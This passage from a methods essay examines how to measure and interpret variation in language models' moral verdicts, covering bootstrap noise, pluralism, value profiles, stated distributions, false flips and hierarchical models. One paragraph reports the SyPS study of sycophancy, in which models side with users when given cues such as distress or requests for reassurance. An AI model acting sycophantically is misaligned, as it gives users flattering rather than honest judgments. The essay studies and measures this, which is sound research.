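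*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) shows how to use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in response probabilities and total variation. To support a claim about moral dilemmas in general, the bootstrap should resample whole scenarios. Resampling the individual answers within each scenario would add more sampling noise to gaps that already contain some. Because an absolute difference can't be negative, the extra noise would push small gaps upwards.

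The bootstrap interval describes the measured gap, which includes noise, so it can't show whether a model differs from people at all. To test this, the researcher can simulate a model with the same answer probabilities as people. For each scenario, she pools the human and model answers, draws two new samples of the original sizes using the pooled share, and records the gap between them. She then averages the gaps across the group of scenarios and repeats the process many times to see what average gap sampling noise alone would produce. An observed average above nearly all the simulated ones is evidence of a real gap.

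If researchers use the same votes to group posts by consensus and to measure the gap, posts that split evenly by chance distort the result for the most divided group. The same problem arises when researchers select evenly split posts. Using half the votes to group or select posts and the other half to measure the gap solves the problem in both cases, but raises the noise floor.

To compare two models, the researcher subtracts one model's gap from the other's on each dilemma and bootstraps the differences. Russo and colleagues ran paired tests of this kind, corrected for the number of comparisons. They found the council significantly better than every other method and the GPT models significantly better than the other families, but most differences between models in the same family could have been due to chance. Without correction for multiple comparisons, five independent tests at the 5%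 level, one for each consensus group, have a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

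## Whether a model's variation should match human disagreement

On the tuition question, one model asked repeatedly answered "acceptable" 85% of the time, while 59% of 32 people asked once each gave that answer. Treating this gap as a fault in the model assumes that a better model, asked repeatedly, would answer "acceptable" 59% of the time.

### Two kinds of spread

Suppose a developer adjusts the model until it answers "acceptable" with probability 0.59, the same as the human share, and a researcher then asks both the people and the model the question a second time. If all 32 people have settled views, the same 19 say "acceptable" and the same 13 say "unacceptable". The model's second answer matches its first with probability 0.59² + 0.41², or 52% of the time. The model therefore reproduces the human percentages by varying its own answers, even though none of the people changed theirs.

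Entropy can separate these two kinds of spread. For two verdicts, one of which has probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 if the verdict is always the same and 1 if the two are equally likely. At 0.59 it is 0.98. Part of this total is the average entropy of each respondent's own answers, called conditional entropy. The rest is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the respondent helps to predict the answer. For the 32 people, conditional entropy is 0 and mutual information is 0.98. For the model, which is a single respondent, it's the other way round.

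A council of ten models, six of which always say "acceptable" and four of which never do, would have the same pattern as the people. Real people are less consistent than the ones in this example, but the forum datasets can't show how much less, because they record each person's verdict only once. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, only 5.3% of the control group changed their verdict or became less confident when they answered again. That suggests most of the spread in forum votes comes from differences between people.

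### The argument for matching

The argument that a model should reproduce human proportions starts from the claim that hard dilemmas have no single right answer. If 19 people accept the refusal, 13 don't, and both sides give sensible reasons, it's hard to say that either side has made a mistake. Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since people also disagree about questions that have one. But the argument still works if nobody can show which answer is right.

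The next premise is that an adviser who always sides with the majority hides reasonable views. On the tuition question, users would never hear the verdict that 41% of people gave. They would also hear a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

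The conclusion that a model's answers should occur in the same proportions as people's doesn't follow from the two premises, because a model can reveal a minority view without adopting it in 41% of its answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can represent a range of views.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | On the tuition question |
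|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains why many people accept the refusal and why others think he should pay |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | Judges by family duty if asked to, or by personal freedom if asked to |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Answers "acceptable" in 59% of samples |

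The first kind is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Both verdicts on the tuition question would qualify.

Only distributional pluralism requires the verdict to vary between samples. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for simulating a population or trying out a survey before giving it to people. They discuss advice under Overton pluralism, in which one answer presents several views, and note that randomness isn't always desirable. Russo and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues when they treat moral advice as matching distributions, but the cited paper gives more support to Overton pluralism for advice.

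### What speaks against matching

Someone who asks for advice usually sees one answer, so if a model's variation matches human disagreement, the advice depends heavily on chance. The man in the tuition dilemma would have a 59% chance of being told that his refusal is acceptable and a 41% chance of being told that it isn't. If his brother asked separately, they would get opposite verdicts 48% of the time. With the original model, which calls the refusal acceptable with probability 0.85, they would get opposite verdicts only 26% of the time.

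A defender of matching can reply that a friend's advice also depends on chance, because another friend might have said something else. Variation also stops one model from pushing millions of users towards the same verdict. But the man knows that his friend is one person with particular views, and he can't tell from the model's answer that the next one might be the opposite. Even if variety benefits users as a group, each user risks acting on a bad answer they happened to get. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that models already give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice affects users' later judgments.

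Another objection is that the share of people who hold a view isn't evidence that the view is right. A defender might answer that it is at least weak evidence, since many people have thought about the question. But even then, matching would be less accurate than always giving the majority answer. If the 59% share meant that "acceptable" had a 59% chance of being right, an adviser who always said "acceptable" would be right 59% of the time, while one who matched the human shares would be right about 52% of the time. The case for matching therefore has to rest on fair representation, not accuracy.

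Representing people fairly requires deciding whom to represent. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general chatbot has no obvious target population, and that a model matching any population will repeat its harmful views in proportion to their popularity. They suggest first removing answers outside a window of reasonable ones. This would exclude some harmful views, but someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that all three kinds of pluralism account too little for how social roles, power and institutions shape people's values, and that a system shouldn't present or give weight to every preference people express.

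A consistent adviser treats like cases alike, and users can learn which way it leans and allow for that. But if it leans the wrong way, it misleads everyone in the same direction. A model can address this risk without giving random verdicts by consistently explaining that people disagree, and why. Giving both sides equal space when 95% of people are on one side creates a false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

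Matching human disagreement is therefore a sensible goal when a model is used to represent a population, but a poor one when it is used to advise a single person. Researchers have mostly tried to achieve this match by changing the prompt.

### Personas and value profiles

If human disagreement comes from differences between people, a model might reproduce it by answering as a different person each time. Russo and colleagues tried two kinds of demographic persona. One gave the model an age and a gender, drawn from those that forum users had stated about themselves. The other used scores from −1 to 1 for age, gender and political leaning, which they inferred from the other Reddit forums where each commenter had posted. The average gaps from human judgments were larger with these personas (0.27 and 0.29) than for the GPT models without a persona (0.23 to 0.25).

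Russo and colleagues then tried varying the values behind each answer, a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works as follows.

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations. This gives an overall distribution, G₀.
2. For each topic t, fit a separate distribution, G_t ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). The number α controls how closely the topics follow the overall distribution, and a larger α keeps them closer.
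3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's distribution as there are human judgments. A profile is a set of values with weights, such as the three most important values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Send the model one request per profile, with an instruction to judge the dilemma entirely by that profile.
5. Compare the share of "acceptable" answers with the human share.

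On the tuition question, one profile might give most weight to autonomy and another to family. The profiles contain no verdicts, so the model still has to work out what each set of values implies.

The method reduced the average gap to 8 percentage points, from 22 for the council of models. It also made the explanations more varied, with the ten most common values falling from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%. When Russo and colleagues replaced the 60 values with the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care and loyalty, the gap didn't improve, so varying the moral instructions isn't enough by itself to reduce it.

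The 8 points probably overstate how well the method would do elsewhere, because the profiles came from explanations of the same dilemmas that Russo and colleagues used to test it. The result also depends heavily on α.

| α | Average gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 13.7 |
| 10 (used in the study) | 8.0 |
| 20 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 14.2 |

A fairer test measured the gap on 300 dilemmas that had not been used to build the list of values. The gap still fell by more than half, from 24 points to 11.

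The result for the most divided dilemmas is harder to explain. Russo and colleagues report that the gap fell from 31 points to 5, but with 32 samples, even a model that matched the observed human shares exactly would show an average gap of about 7 points from sampling noise. They may have reduced this noise by averaging several runs before calculating the gap, but their description of the method doesn't include that step.

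If a model's verdict depends mostly on the value profile it is given, its answers vary because the profiles differ, much as people's answers vary because their values differ. A user who sees one answer still gets a random profile. If users could choose the values themselves, the profile would no longer be random, and the method would become a form of steerable pluralism.

### Adding randomness inside the model

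Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tried to bring models' judgments closer to people's by disturbing the models' internal calculations. They used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. The groups differ in features such as age, number, or whether they are crossing legally. For each of nine such differences, Kwon and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios and measured the probabilities that 32 open-weight models assigned to "Case 1" and "Case 2".

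Kwon and colleagues then applied dropout while the models were answering, although developers normally use it only during training. Dropout randomly sets a share of a model's attention weights to zero, in this case 5% or 10%. These weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

To see what kind of uncertainty this added, they divided entropy into the same parts as in the tuition example, but across scenarios instead of respondents:

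total entropy = H(average of p)
conditional entropy = average of H(p)
mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy,

where p is the model's probability of choosing one of the cases in a scenario. Suppose that p is 0.5 in each of two scenarios. Total entropy is 1, conditional entropy is 1 and mutual information is 0, because the model is undecided in both. If p is 0.9 in one scenario and 0.1 in the other, total entropy is still 1. But conditional entropy is now 0.47 and mutual information is 0.53, because the model has a clear preference in each scenario and the preference depends on the scenario.

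Dropout increased total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged. This means the models' choices depended more on the scenario, while their average uncertainty within each scenario stayed about the same. Dropout may have weakened a tendency to choose the same case number regardless of who was in danger, though the study didn't test this.

At the 10% dropout rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, seven moved further away and one didn't change. For Llama-3.1-70B, the distance fell from 0.70 to 0.55. The distance compares nine average effects, such as how much being young raises a character's chance of being spared. A model could match all nine averages while giving the same verdict every time on each scenario, so the study doesn't show that dropout reproduces human disagreement about a particular dilemma.

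The paper's title and conclusion attribute the improvement to lower confidence, but the unchanged conditional entropy makes that doubtful. Kwon and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they note that dropout made some preferences, including those about age and species, less like those of humans, and that more random choices could be dangerous when the stakes are high. They also leave open whether machines should copy human judgments or try to improve on them.

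### Putting the disagreement into one answer

A model can describe the disagreement in a single response instead of leaving the answer each user gets to chance. Russo and colleagues tested this with a version of their method that merges several value profiles into one explanation. They had 100 people each rate a merged and an ordinary explanation for five dilemmas on a seven-point scale. The merged explanations scored higher for reflecting several reasonable views (4.46 against 4.11) and about the same for clarity and usefulness.

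People preferred the merged version in 258 of 500 comparisons (51.6%). If people had no preference, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. That is hard to reconcile with the significant preference Russo and colleagues report (p = 0.032). The result is better read as no clear preference either way, though it suggests that including more views didn't put people off.

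Merging views this way requires several model responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to present several views directly, without a second model to combine them.

The man still can't tell from an explanation of both sides how many people take each one. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model for the distribution of human answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model: reading its token probabilities, asking it for a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asking it to state the percentages.

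The first test used a biased coin. The prompt gave the model the chance of heads and instructed it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the chance given in the prompt. Its results were much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

Meister and colleagues found the same pattern with real opinions. They asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women had answered survey questions, or how much they wanted to read particular books. GPT-4's average total variation from the human answers was 0.55 with token probabilities, 0.28 with sequences and 0.23 with stated percentages. Its token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.36. These averages include prompts that made the task easier by showing the model the true distributions for five similar questions.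 The models are now old, and few of the questions were moral dilemmas.

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on moral judgments. They collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 people in the United States, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from earlier studies, and half were new versions that changed morally relevant details, such as how much harm an action caused. For the usual method, they asked each model to rate each scenario 500 times at temperature 1. For the direct method, they asked once, at temperature 0, what share of people would choose each rating. They also tried asking for only the mean and standard deviation and calculating a distribution from those.

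A second set of questions came from an international survey on family and gender roles in 32 countries. The survey data appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models probably had not memorized the exact results. The table gives the total variation between the models' distributions and the human ones. The last two columns use the combined figures for all countries.

| Method | GPT-5, moral scenarios | GPT-4.1, family survey | Llama 3.3 70B, family survey |
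|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Demographic personas | Not tested | Not tested | 0.37 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Stated shares | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Asking for the shares roughly halved the distance for GPT-5 and reduced it by three-quarters for GPT-4.1. It worked less well for Qwen3-32B, which gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and had an average distance of 0.55 on those. Its average distance was lower, at 0.37, when it was asked for the mean and standard deviation.

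The comparison on the moral scenarios isn't quite fair, because the repeated prompt asked for the model's own rating, while the direct prompt asked how people would answer. The family survey avoids this problem, because its repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. On that survey, the models were still much better at estimating human disagreement directly than at reproducing it one answer at a time.

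Personas did better than repeated sampling on the family survey, unlike in Russo and colleagues' study. These personas were more detailed, since Dillion and colleagues gave Llama each participant's real country, religion, education and employment as well as age and sex. Views on family roles probably also depend more on such traits than verdicts on everyday quarrels do. Even so, Llama's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the individual participants it was imitating.

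For the tuition question, a researcher could ask the model how many of 100 people would find the refusal acceptable. If the answer were 60, a chatbot could tell the man that about six in ten people would accept his decision, and explain why the others wouldn't. He and his brother would each get the split in one answer. But this figure is a prediction about other people, so it can't replace the model's own baseline of 0.85. The prediction can also be wrong, and the model's confidence only partly indicates when. In Dillion and colleagues' study, GPT-5's confidence correlated with smaller errors in its estimates of the human distribution (−0.39) but had almost no correlation with the error in its own moral ratings (−0.02).

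## Scenarios on which the model's judgment is unstable

If the 20 samples on the tuition question had split 11 to 9 instead of 17 to 3, the modal judgment would still be "acceptable", but another 20 samples could easily reverse it. If an experimenter then added an argument and the verdict changed, she would have little evidence that the argument caused the change. She needs to know how unstable the model's judgment is on a scenario before using it.

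### Two measures of instability

Normalized entropy extends the entropy formula for two verdicts to any number of them:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ p_k log p_k, summed over the K possible verdicts,

where p_k is the share of samples with verdict k, and a verdict that never appears adds nothing. The result is 0 if every sample gives the same verdict and 1 if all K verdicts are equally frequent.

The other measure is agreement over repeated runs, which is the chance that fresh samples all give the same verdict. If there are two possible verdicts and the model gives one of them with probability p, this chance is p² + (1 − p)² for two samples and p³ + (1 − p)³ for three.

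| "Acceptable" verdicts | Normalized entropy | Two samples agree | Three samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 17 of 20 | 0.61 | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| 11 of 20 | 0.99 | 50.5% | 25.8% |

With two possible verdicts, the probability that two samples agree can't fall below 50%, and the probability that three all agree can't fall below 25%. A split of 11 to 9 across 20 samples is therefore close to the maximum instability on both measures.

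Entropy rises steeply and then flattens as answers become more evenly split. Going from 20 of 20 matching answers to 19 of 20 raises it from 0 to 0.29, while going from 14 of 20 to 11 of 20 raises it from 0.88 to 0.99. It is therefore better for detecting the first stray answers than for telling a 70–30 split from a 55–45 one.

Entropy also depends on the number of possible verdicts and the number of samples, so entropies are comparable only when both are the same. If the 17–3 and 11–9 splits were between two of the forum's five labels, the entropies would be 0.26 and 0.43, because entropy is divided by log K, which is larger for five labels. Small samples make entropy too low on average. Three samples from a scenario with a response probability of 0.85 are often unanimous, so their average entropy is 0.35 instead of the true 0.61.

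Even 20 samples give only a rough estimate for one scenario. If 17 of the 20 give the same judgment, the 95% confidence interval for that judgment's probability is 0.64 to 0.95, and the entropy could be anywhere from 0.94 to 0.29 bits.

### Which scenarios are unstable

For the unedited forum posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy over the five labels using the 200 posts with 15 samples each, and agreement using the three runs on the full collection.

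| Model | Mean normalized entropy | All three runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 96.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 86.6% |

A 14–1 split has an entropy of 0.15 on this scale. DeepSeek's average matches that of a model that split 14–1 on every post, and GPT-4.1's matches that of a model that split 14–1 on about 28% of posts and was unanimous on the rest. The models ran at temperature 0.4, so their verdicts would probably have varied more at temperature 1.

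Entropy on the original posts predicted how often the verdict flipped when the post was edited. The correlation was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek, with the other two models in between. In a fitted statistical model, the chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at an entropy of 0.4.

To get these correlations, van Nuenen and Sachdeva split the 15 runs. Run 1 supplied the baseline verdict, and runs 2 to 15 supplied the entropy. Suppose a model answers NTA 14 times and YTA once, and the stray YTA happens to be run 1. Every edited version that gets NTA then counts as a flip. If the entropy included run 1, the same stray answer would also raise the entropy above 0, so flips and entropy would rise together even if the edits had no effect. Leaving run 1 out gives an entropy of 0 and breaks that link. (The study's abstract gives higher correlations, 0.37 to 0.71,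 and doesn't explain the difference.)

A second problem remains even with the split. If a model answers NTA with probability 0.6, runs 2 to 15 will have high entropy, and the edited versions will often differ from run 1 even if the edits have no effect. The correlation therefore shows that unstable scenarios produce more flips, but not that edits influence them more.

Instability also varies with the verdict. Under the edits, verdicts that no one was at fault flipped in 54.0% of cases and verdicts that everyone was at fault in 50.6%, compared with 29.8% when only the narrator was at fault and 8.9% when only the other party was. The exact rates are doubtful. The other party alone was at fault in 55.6% of baseline verdicts, so the four rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the study reports 12.4%. One passage also gives 30.2% instead of 54.0% for verdicts that no one was at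 fault. The ordering is easier to believe, since blaming the other party was also the most stable verdict when the researchers changed how they asked for it.

Some of the pattern would appear even if the models treated all verdicts alike. NTA is by far the most common label, so a baseline with a rare label is more likely to be a chance result, and the next sample will then tend to return to NTA. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly attribute the general movement towards "other at fault" to how common that verdict is.

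Across all the edits, 42% of flips also disappear when verdicts are grouped only by whether they blame or clear the narrator. The share was 72% for GPT-4.1 but only 22% for Qwen, which seldom used the two shared verdicts.

Some evidence suggests that instability comes partly from the dilemma itself. The same study looked for signs of rechecking in the reasoning of three models, such as going back over the facts or reconsidering a first leaning. If one model rechecked on a scenario, the others did so 85.2% of the time. On scenarios where rechecking appeared under all three ways of asking for a verdict, the verdicts agreed across them 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where it never appeared. Rechecking might therefore be a warning sign of instability, but it doesn't explain why a scenario is hard.

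A verdict can also be stable under one kind of change to a scenario and unstable under another, so low entropy on one wording does not guarantee the same verdict on a different wording. On 37.9% of the dilemmas (by coincidence the same figure), verdicts stayed the same after trivial edits but flipped when the story was retold from another point of view.

### Stable averages and unstable items

An average over many scenarios can stay the same while the individual verdicts change. Yorke (2026) measured this in *Behind Aggregate Scores* using Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges which of two others answered a prompt better. Yorke ran the judge, a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, three times on the same 500 prompts and answers with identical instructions. The overall scores, out of 100, were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on an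 average of 21.2% of prompts between any two runs.

Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the score barely moved. Similarly, a model could call 60% of a set of moral scenarios acceptable in each of two runs but change its verdict on a fifth of the set.

The 21.2% rate may not apply to moral questions. Yorke chose two models of nearly equal quality, which makes close calls common, and each outcome combined two judgments, one for each order of the answers. The rate also dropped from between 17.7% and 21.2% when the judge reasoned first to between 2.0% and 7.0% when it gave the verdict alone.

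Yorke then changed the instructions and asked how many additional outcomes changed. If D_AB is the share of prompts on which a run with instructions A differs from a run with instructions B, and D_AA and D_BB are the shares that change when each version is simply rerun, then

excess = D_AB − (D_AA + D_BB)/2.

New instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes. Rerunning the two versions without changes altered 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes, so the new instructions exceeded the average rerun rate by 6.7 percentage points. The overall score moved by only half a point.

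With two verdicts and one sample per condition, the excess has a simple meaning. Let the response probability on a scenario be p under A and q under B. Then D_AA is 2p(1 − p), D_BB is 2q(1 − q), and D_AB is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Substituting these into the formula leaves

excess = (p − q)².

If an argument lowers the response probability from 0.85 to 0.60 on every scenario, the excess is 0.0625, or about six additional changed verdicts per 100 scenarios. An excess of a few percentage points can therefore reflect a large shift in response probability. The square root of the excess, here 0.25, is a better guide to the size of the shift.

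Yorke's data also help answer the question left open by the correlation between entropy and flips. A separate run measured the strength of the judge's preference on each prompt, from 0 for a tie to 2 for the strongest.

| Strength of preference | Outcome changed on a rerun | Excess when instructions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 18.8 points |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | 21.5 points |
| 1 | 17.6% | 23.4 points |
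| 1.5 | 4.3% | 7.6 points |
| 2 | 5.5% | 10.3 points |

The excess, averaged over seven alternative sets of instructions, was larger on weak preferences than on strong ones, so the close calls responded more to the instructions even after subtracting the changes that reruns produce. But the difference was much smaller than in the rerun column, and the exact ties weren't the most responsive. If the same holds for moral dilemmas, false flips exaggerate how much more easily a model's judgments can be changed on its unstable scenarios.

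### False flips

A false flip is a change in the modal judgment when the response probability hasn't changed. Suppose a researcher takes the majority verdict from N samples before and after a treatment that has no effect. If each majority has probability m of being the more likely verdict, the two majorities differ with probability 2m(1 − m).

With a response probability of 0.55 and three samples, the majority-vote errors calculated earlier give an m of 0.575. The two majorities then differ 49% of the time, almost as often as two fair coin tosses. With a response probability of 0.9, m is 0.972 and the majorities differ 5% of the time.

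| Response probability, unchanged | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 15 | N = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50% | 49% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

On near-ties, even 101 samples don't remove false flips. A study with many near-ties will therefore report many flips whatever its treatment does.

The noise floor has to be measured the same way the study counts flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a flip when one verdict on an edited post differed from the majority of three verdicts on the original. Their noise floor was the share of posts on which the three original verdicts weren't unanimous, which averaged 8.3%. But one new verdict differs from a majority of three less often than three verdicts differ among themselves. If the model chooses between two verdicts on a post, the flip rate from resampling alone is between one-third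 and two-thirds of the three-run disagreement rate, or about 3% to 6% here. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, so they probably had a small real effect. For GPT-4.1, the expected rate from resampling alone is 1% to 3%, and the observed rate was 7.3%.

Some studies do not measure how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measured how far social cues change sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. It tested nine open-weight models on eight versions of each situation, one neutral and the others with a cue such as distress or a request for reassurance, and labelled each response as sycophantic or not. Its sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions that got different labels. The largest possible score is 0.57, when four versions get each label. If a model's answers are sampled and every version has a 0.55 chance of a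 sycophantic response, the expected score is 0.495, even though the cues have no effect. Running the neutral version eight times would show how much of the score comes from random variation. The paper's comparisons of each cue with the neutral prompt are more reliable, because random variation does not favour either direction on average. Requests for reassurance often made the models more sycophantic, and instructions to judge independently tended to make them less so.

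Counting flips can also miss real effects. Suppose that after an argument is added, the number of "acceptable" verdicts out of 20 falls from 11 to 9 in one scenario and from 17 to 12 in another. Only the first counts as a flip, because its majority verdict changes, even though the second scenario shows the larger shift.

| | Before | After | Modal judgment | Shift | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
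| First scenario | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Flips | 10 points | 0.6 |
| Second scenario | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 | Stays "acceptable" | 25 points | 1.8 |

The evidence for an effect is much stronger on the second scenario, though still only suggestive at 1.8 standard errors, but a count of flips shows an effect only on the first. Such a study should therefore report the shift in response probability as its main result, with flips as a supplement.

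### Dropping, weighting or resampling

The simplest remedy is to drop the unstable scenarios. This removes most false flips but leaves only easy cases. Suppose a study has 100 scenarios, 70 with a response probability of 0.95 and 30 with 0.55, and an argument lowers the probability by 1 percentage point in the first group and 15 in the second. The average shift is 5.2 points across all scenarios but 1 point without the unstable ones, so researchers who dropped them would conclude that arguments hardly affect the model.

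The scenarios near an even split are also the most informative about some questions. Huang, in the experiment on approval and opposition questions, modelled the probability of a verdict as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, m is how far the form of the question pushes the answer, and s is how gradually the verdict changes as the stance changes. Take m = 0.1 and s = 0.2. On a dilemma with a stance of 0, the two forms of the question give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, a gap of 24 points. With a stance of 0.8 they give 0.99 and 0.97. The push is equally strong in both cases, but on the second dilemma it is nearly invisible. Huang notes that the dilemmas nearest a tie supply most of the information about m and s, so a researcher who drops them loses the ability to measure either.

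Dropping unstable scenarios is also unreliable when the screening uses few samples. If a researcher keeps only scenarios on which three samples agree, she will keep 26% of those with a 0.55 probability of an "acceptable" answer and discard 38% of those with a 0.85 probability. If she then reuses the three samples as her baseline, every remaining scenario has a baseline of 0 or 1. When she asks again, a scenario with a true probability of 0.85 and a baseline of 1 will appear to fall by 15 points on average, even if the treatment has no effect. To avoid this, she needs fresh baseline samples after the screening.

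A scenario can reasonably be dropped if, for example, it is missing a fact or two people in it could both be "the main actor". A researcher can usually find these faults by reading the scenario, and she should decide whether to drop it before seeing how that would change the results.

Giving unstable scenarios less weight is a milder version of dropping them. The usual weight is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate, and the variance of an estimated response probability is p(1 − p)/N. A scenario at 0.95 therefore gets about five times the weight of one at 0.55. In the example with 100 scenarios, weighting reduces the average shift from 5.2 points to 2.1. These weights are suitable if the treatment has the same effect on every scenario, which is unlikely because probabilities near 0 or 1 have less room to move. The weight also becomes infinite when all 20 of 20 samples give the same response,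 because the estimated variance is zero. Equal weights are safer for an average over scenarios.

Resampling keeps every scenario and reduces the noise in the estimates, but the model's answers remain as mixed as before. Near-ties require many samples. A researcher needs about 390 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in probability from 0.55 to 0.45 on a single scenario. Measuring the average shift over many scenarios takes far fewer samples per scenario, because the average is much more precise than the estimate for any one scenario.

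The researcher might group scenarios into stability bands by the share of the leading verdict, for example at least 0.9, from 0.7 to 0.9, and below 0.7, and report the number of scenarios, average shift and flip rate for each band. This would show whether an effect comes from the least stable scenarios. The bands must be based on samples used nowhere else in the analysis, as in Yorke's table, where a separate run supplied the strength of preference. Otherwise, a scenario that looked stable by chance will seem to become less stable in the treatment condition.

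Bands and equal weights, with extra samples where the budget allows, are enough for most studies, but a study that makes claims about individual scenarios needs more.

### A hierarchical model

With only a few samples per scenario, the most extreme estimates are usually partly due to chance. A hierarchical model corrects for this by estimating all the scenarios together. It treats their response probabilities as draws from a common distribution and pulls noisy estimates towards the centre of that distribution, an adjustment called shrinkage.

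Let k_ic be the number of "acceptable" verdicts among N_ic samples for scenario i in condition c, and let t_c be 0 for the baseline and 1 for the treatment. The model is

k_ic ~ Binomial(N_ic, p_ic)
ln(p_ic / (1 − p_ic)) = α_i + β_i × t_c
α_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²)
β_i ~ Normal(δ, ω²).

The second line models the log-odds, which can take any value, so the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. α_i is the baseline leaning on scenario i, and β_i is the effect of the treatment on it. Across scenarios, the leanings have mean μ and spread τ, and the effects have mean δ and spread ω. The software estimates all of these from the data at once. If the study uses several wordings, the second line needs a further term for each wording.

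The Dirichlet method that Lourie and colleagues applied to the votes in SCRUPLES shrinks estimates in the same way. If response probabilities follow a Beta(3, 1) distribution across scenarios, the estimate is 0.86 for a result of 3 out of 3 and 0.96 for 20 out of 20. The first estimate is lower because three samples are much weaker evidence than twenty that the model always answers the same way.

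Log-odds also help to explain why unstable scenarios move more. An argument that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 everywhere reduces a response probability of 0.55 to 0.43, a shift of 12 points, but reduces 0.95 only to 0.92. The fitted β_i would show the same effect on both, whereas a comparison in percentage points might suggest that the argument was more persuasive on the unstable scenarios.

The statistical model can give each scenario a probability of having flipped, rather than a yes or no. For scenarios where "acceptable" led, this is the chance that the true response probability was above 0.5 before the treatment and below 0.5 after it. The expected number of real flips is the sum of these chances, plus the same sum for changes in the other direction. A change from 11 of 20 to 9 of 20 adds only part of a flip.

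The results depend on the assumed distribution of leanings. If a model is nearly certain on most dilemmas, judging some strongly acceptable and others strongly unacceptable, the leanings form two clusters, and a single bell curve will pull estimates towards a middle where few scenarios lie. A mixture of two curves would fit better. With only 10 or 20 scenarios, the data provide little information about τ and ω, so the amount of shrinkage depends largely on the starting assumptions. The report should give the raw counts beside the fitted values.

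### Measuring a shift from a baseline distribution

Wang and Koch first recorded each model's baseline distribution over the seven ratings. They then presented the dilemma again with a line such as "Your previous answer was: 5" and a short argument for a different rating, and recorded the new distribution.

They measured the change in the probability of the suggested rating and of the original modal rating. They also used the Wasserstein distance, and compared how far the mean moved with the distance between the original and suggested ratings.

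Suppose a model rates the refusal to pay for the brother's tuition, and the argument favours a rating of 2 (the numbers are invented).

| Rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The modal rating is 5 both times, so there is no flip. The probability of the suggested rating rose by only 0.05, but the probability of the original rating fell by 0.20, and the mean fell from 5.2 to 4.35. The Wasserstein distance is 0.85, or 28% of the three-point distance between the original and suggested ratings.

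Wang and Koch's results had a similar pattern when the suggested rating was far away. When it was four points away, GPT-4o's original rating lost an average of 0.305 in probability, while the suggested rating gained 0.001. The argument made the model less certain but did not shift it to the suggested rating. When the suggested rating was two points away, most of the models that Wang and Koch class as newer moved at least 70% of the lost probability to it.

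Reminding the model of its previous answer could itself affect its response, so Wang and Koch included control trials with the reminder but no argument. However, their main measures subtract the original baseline, which has no reminder. Subtracting the reminder-only distribution would better isolate the argument's effect.
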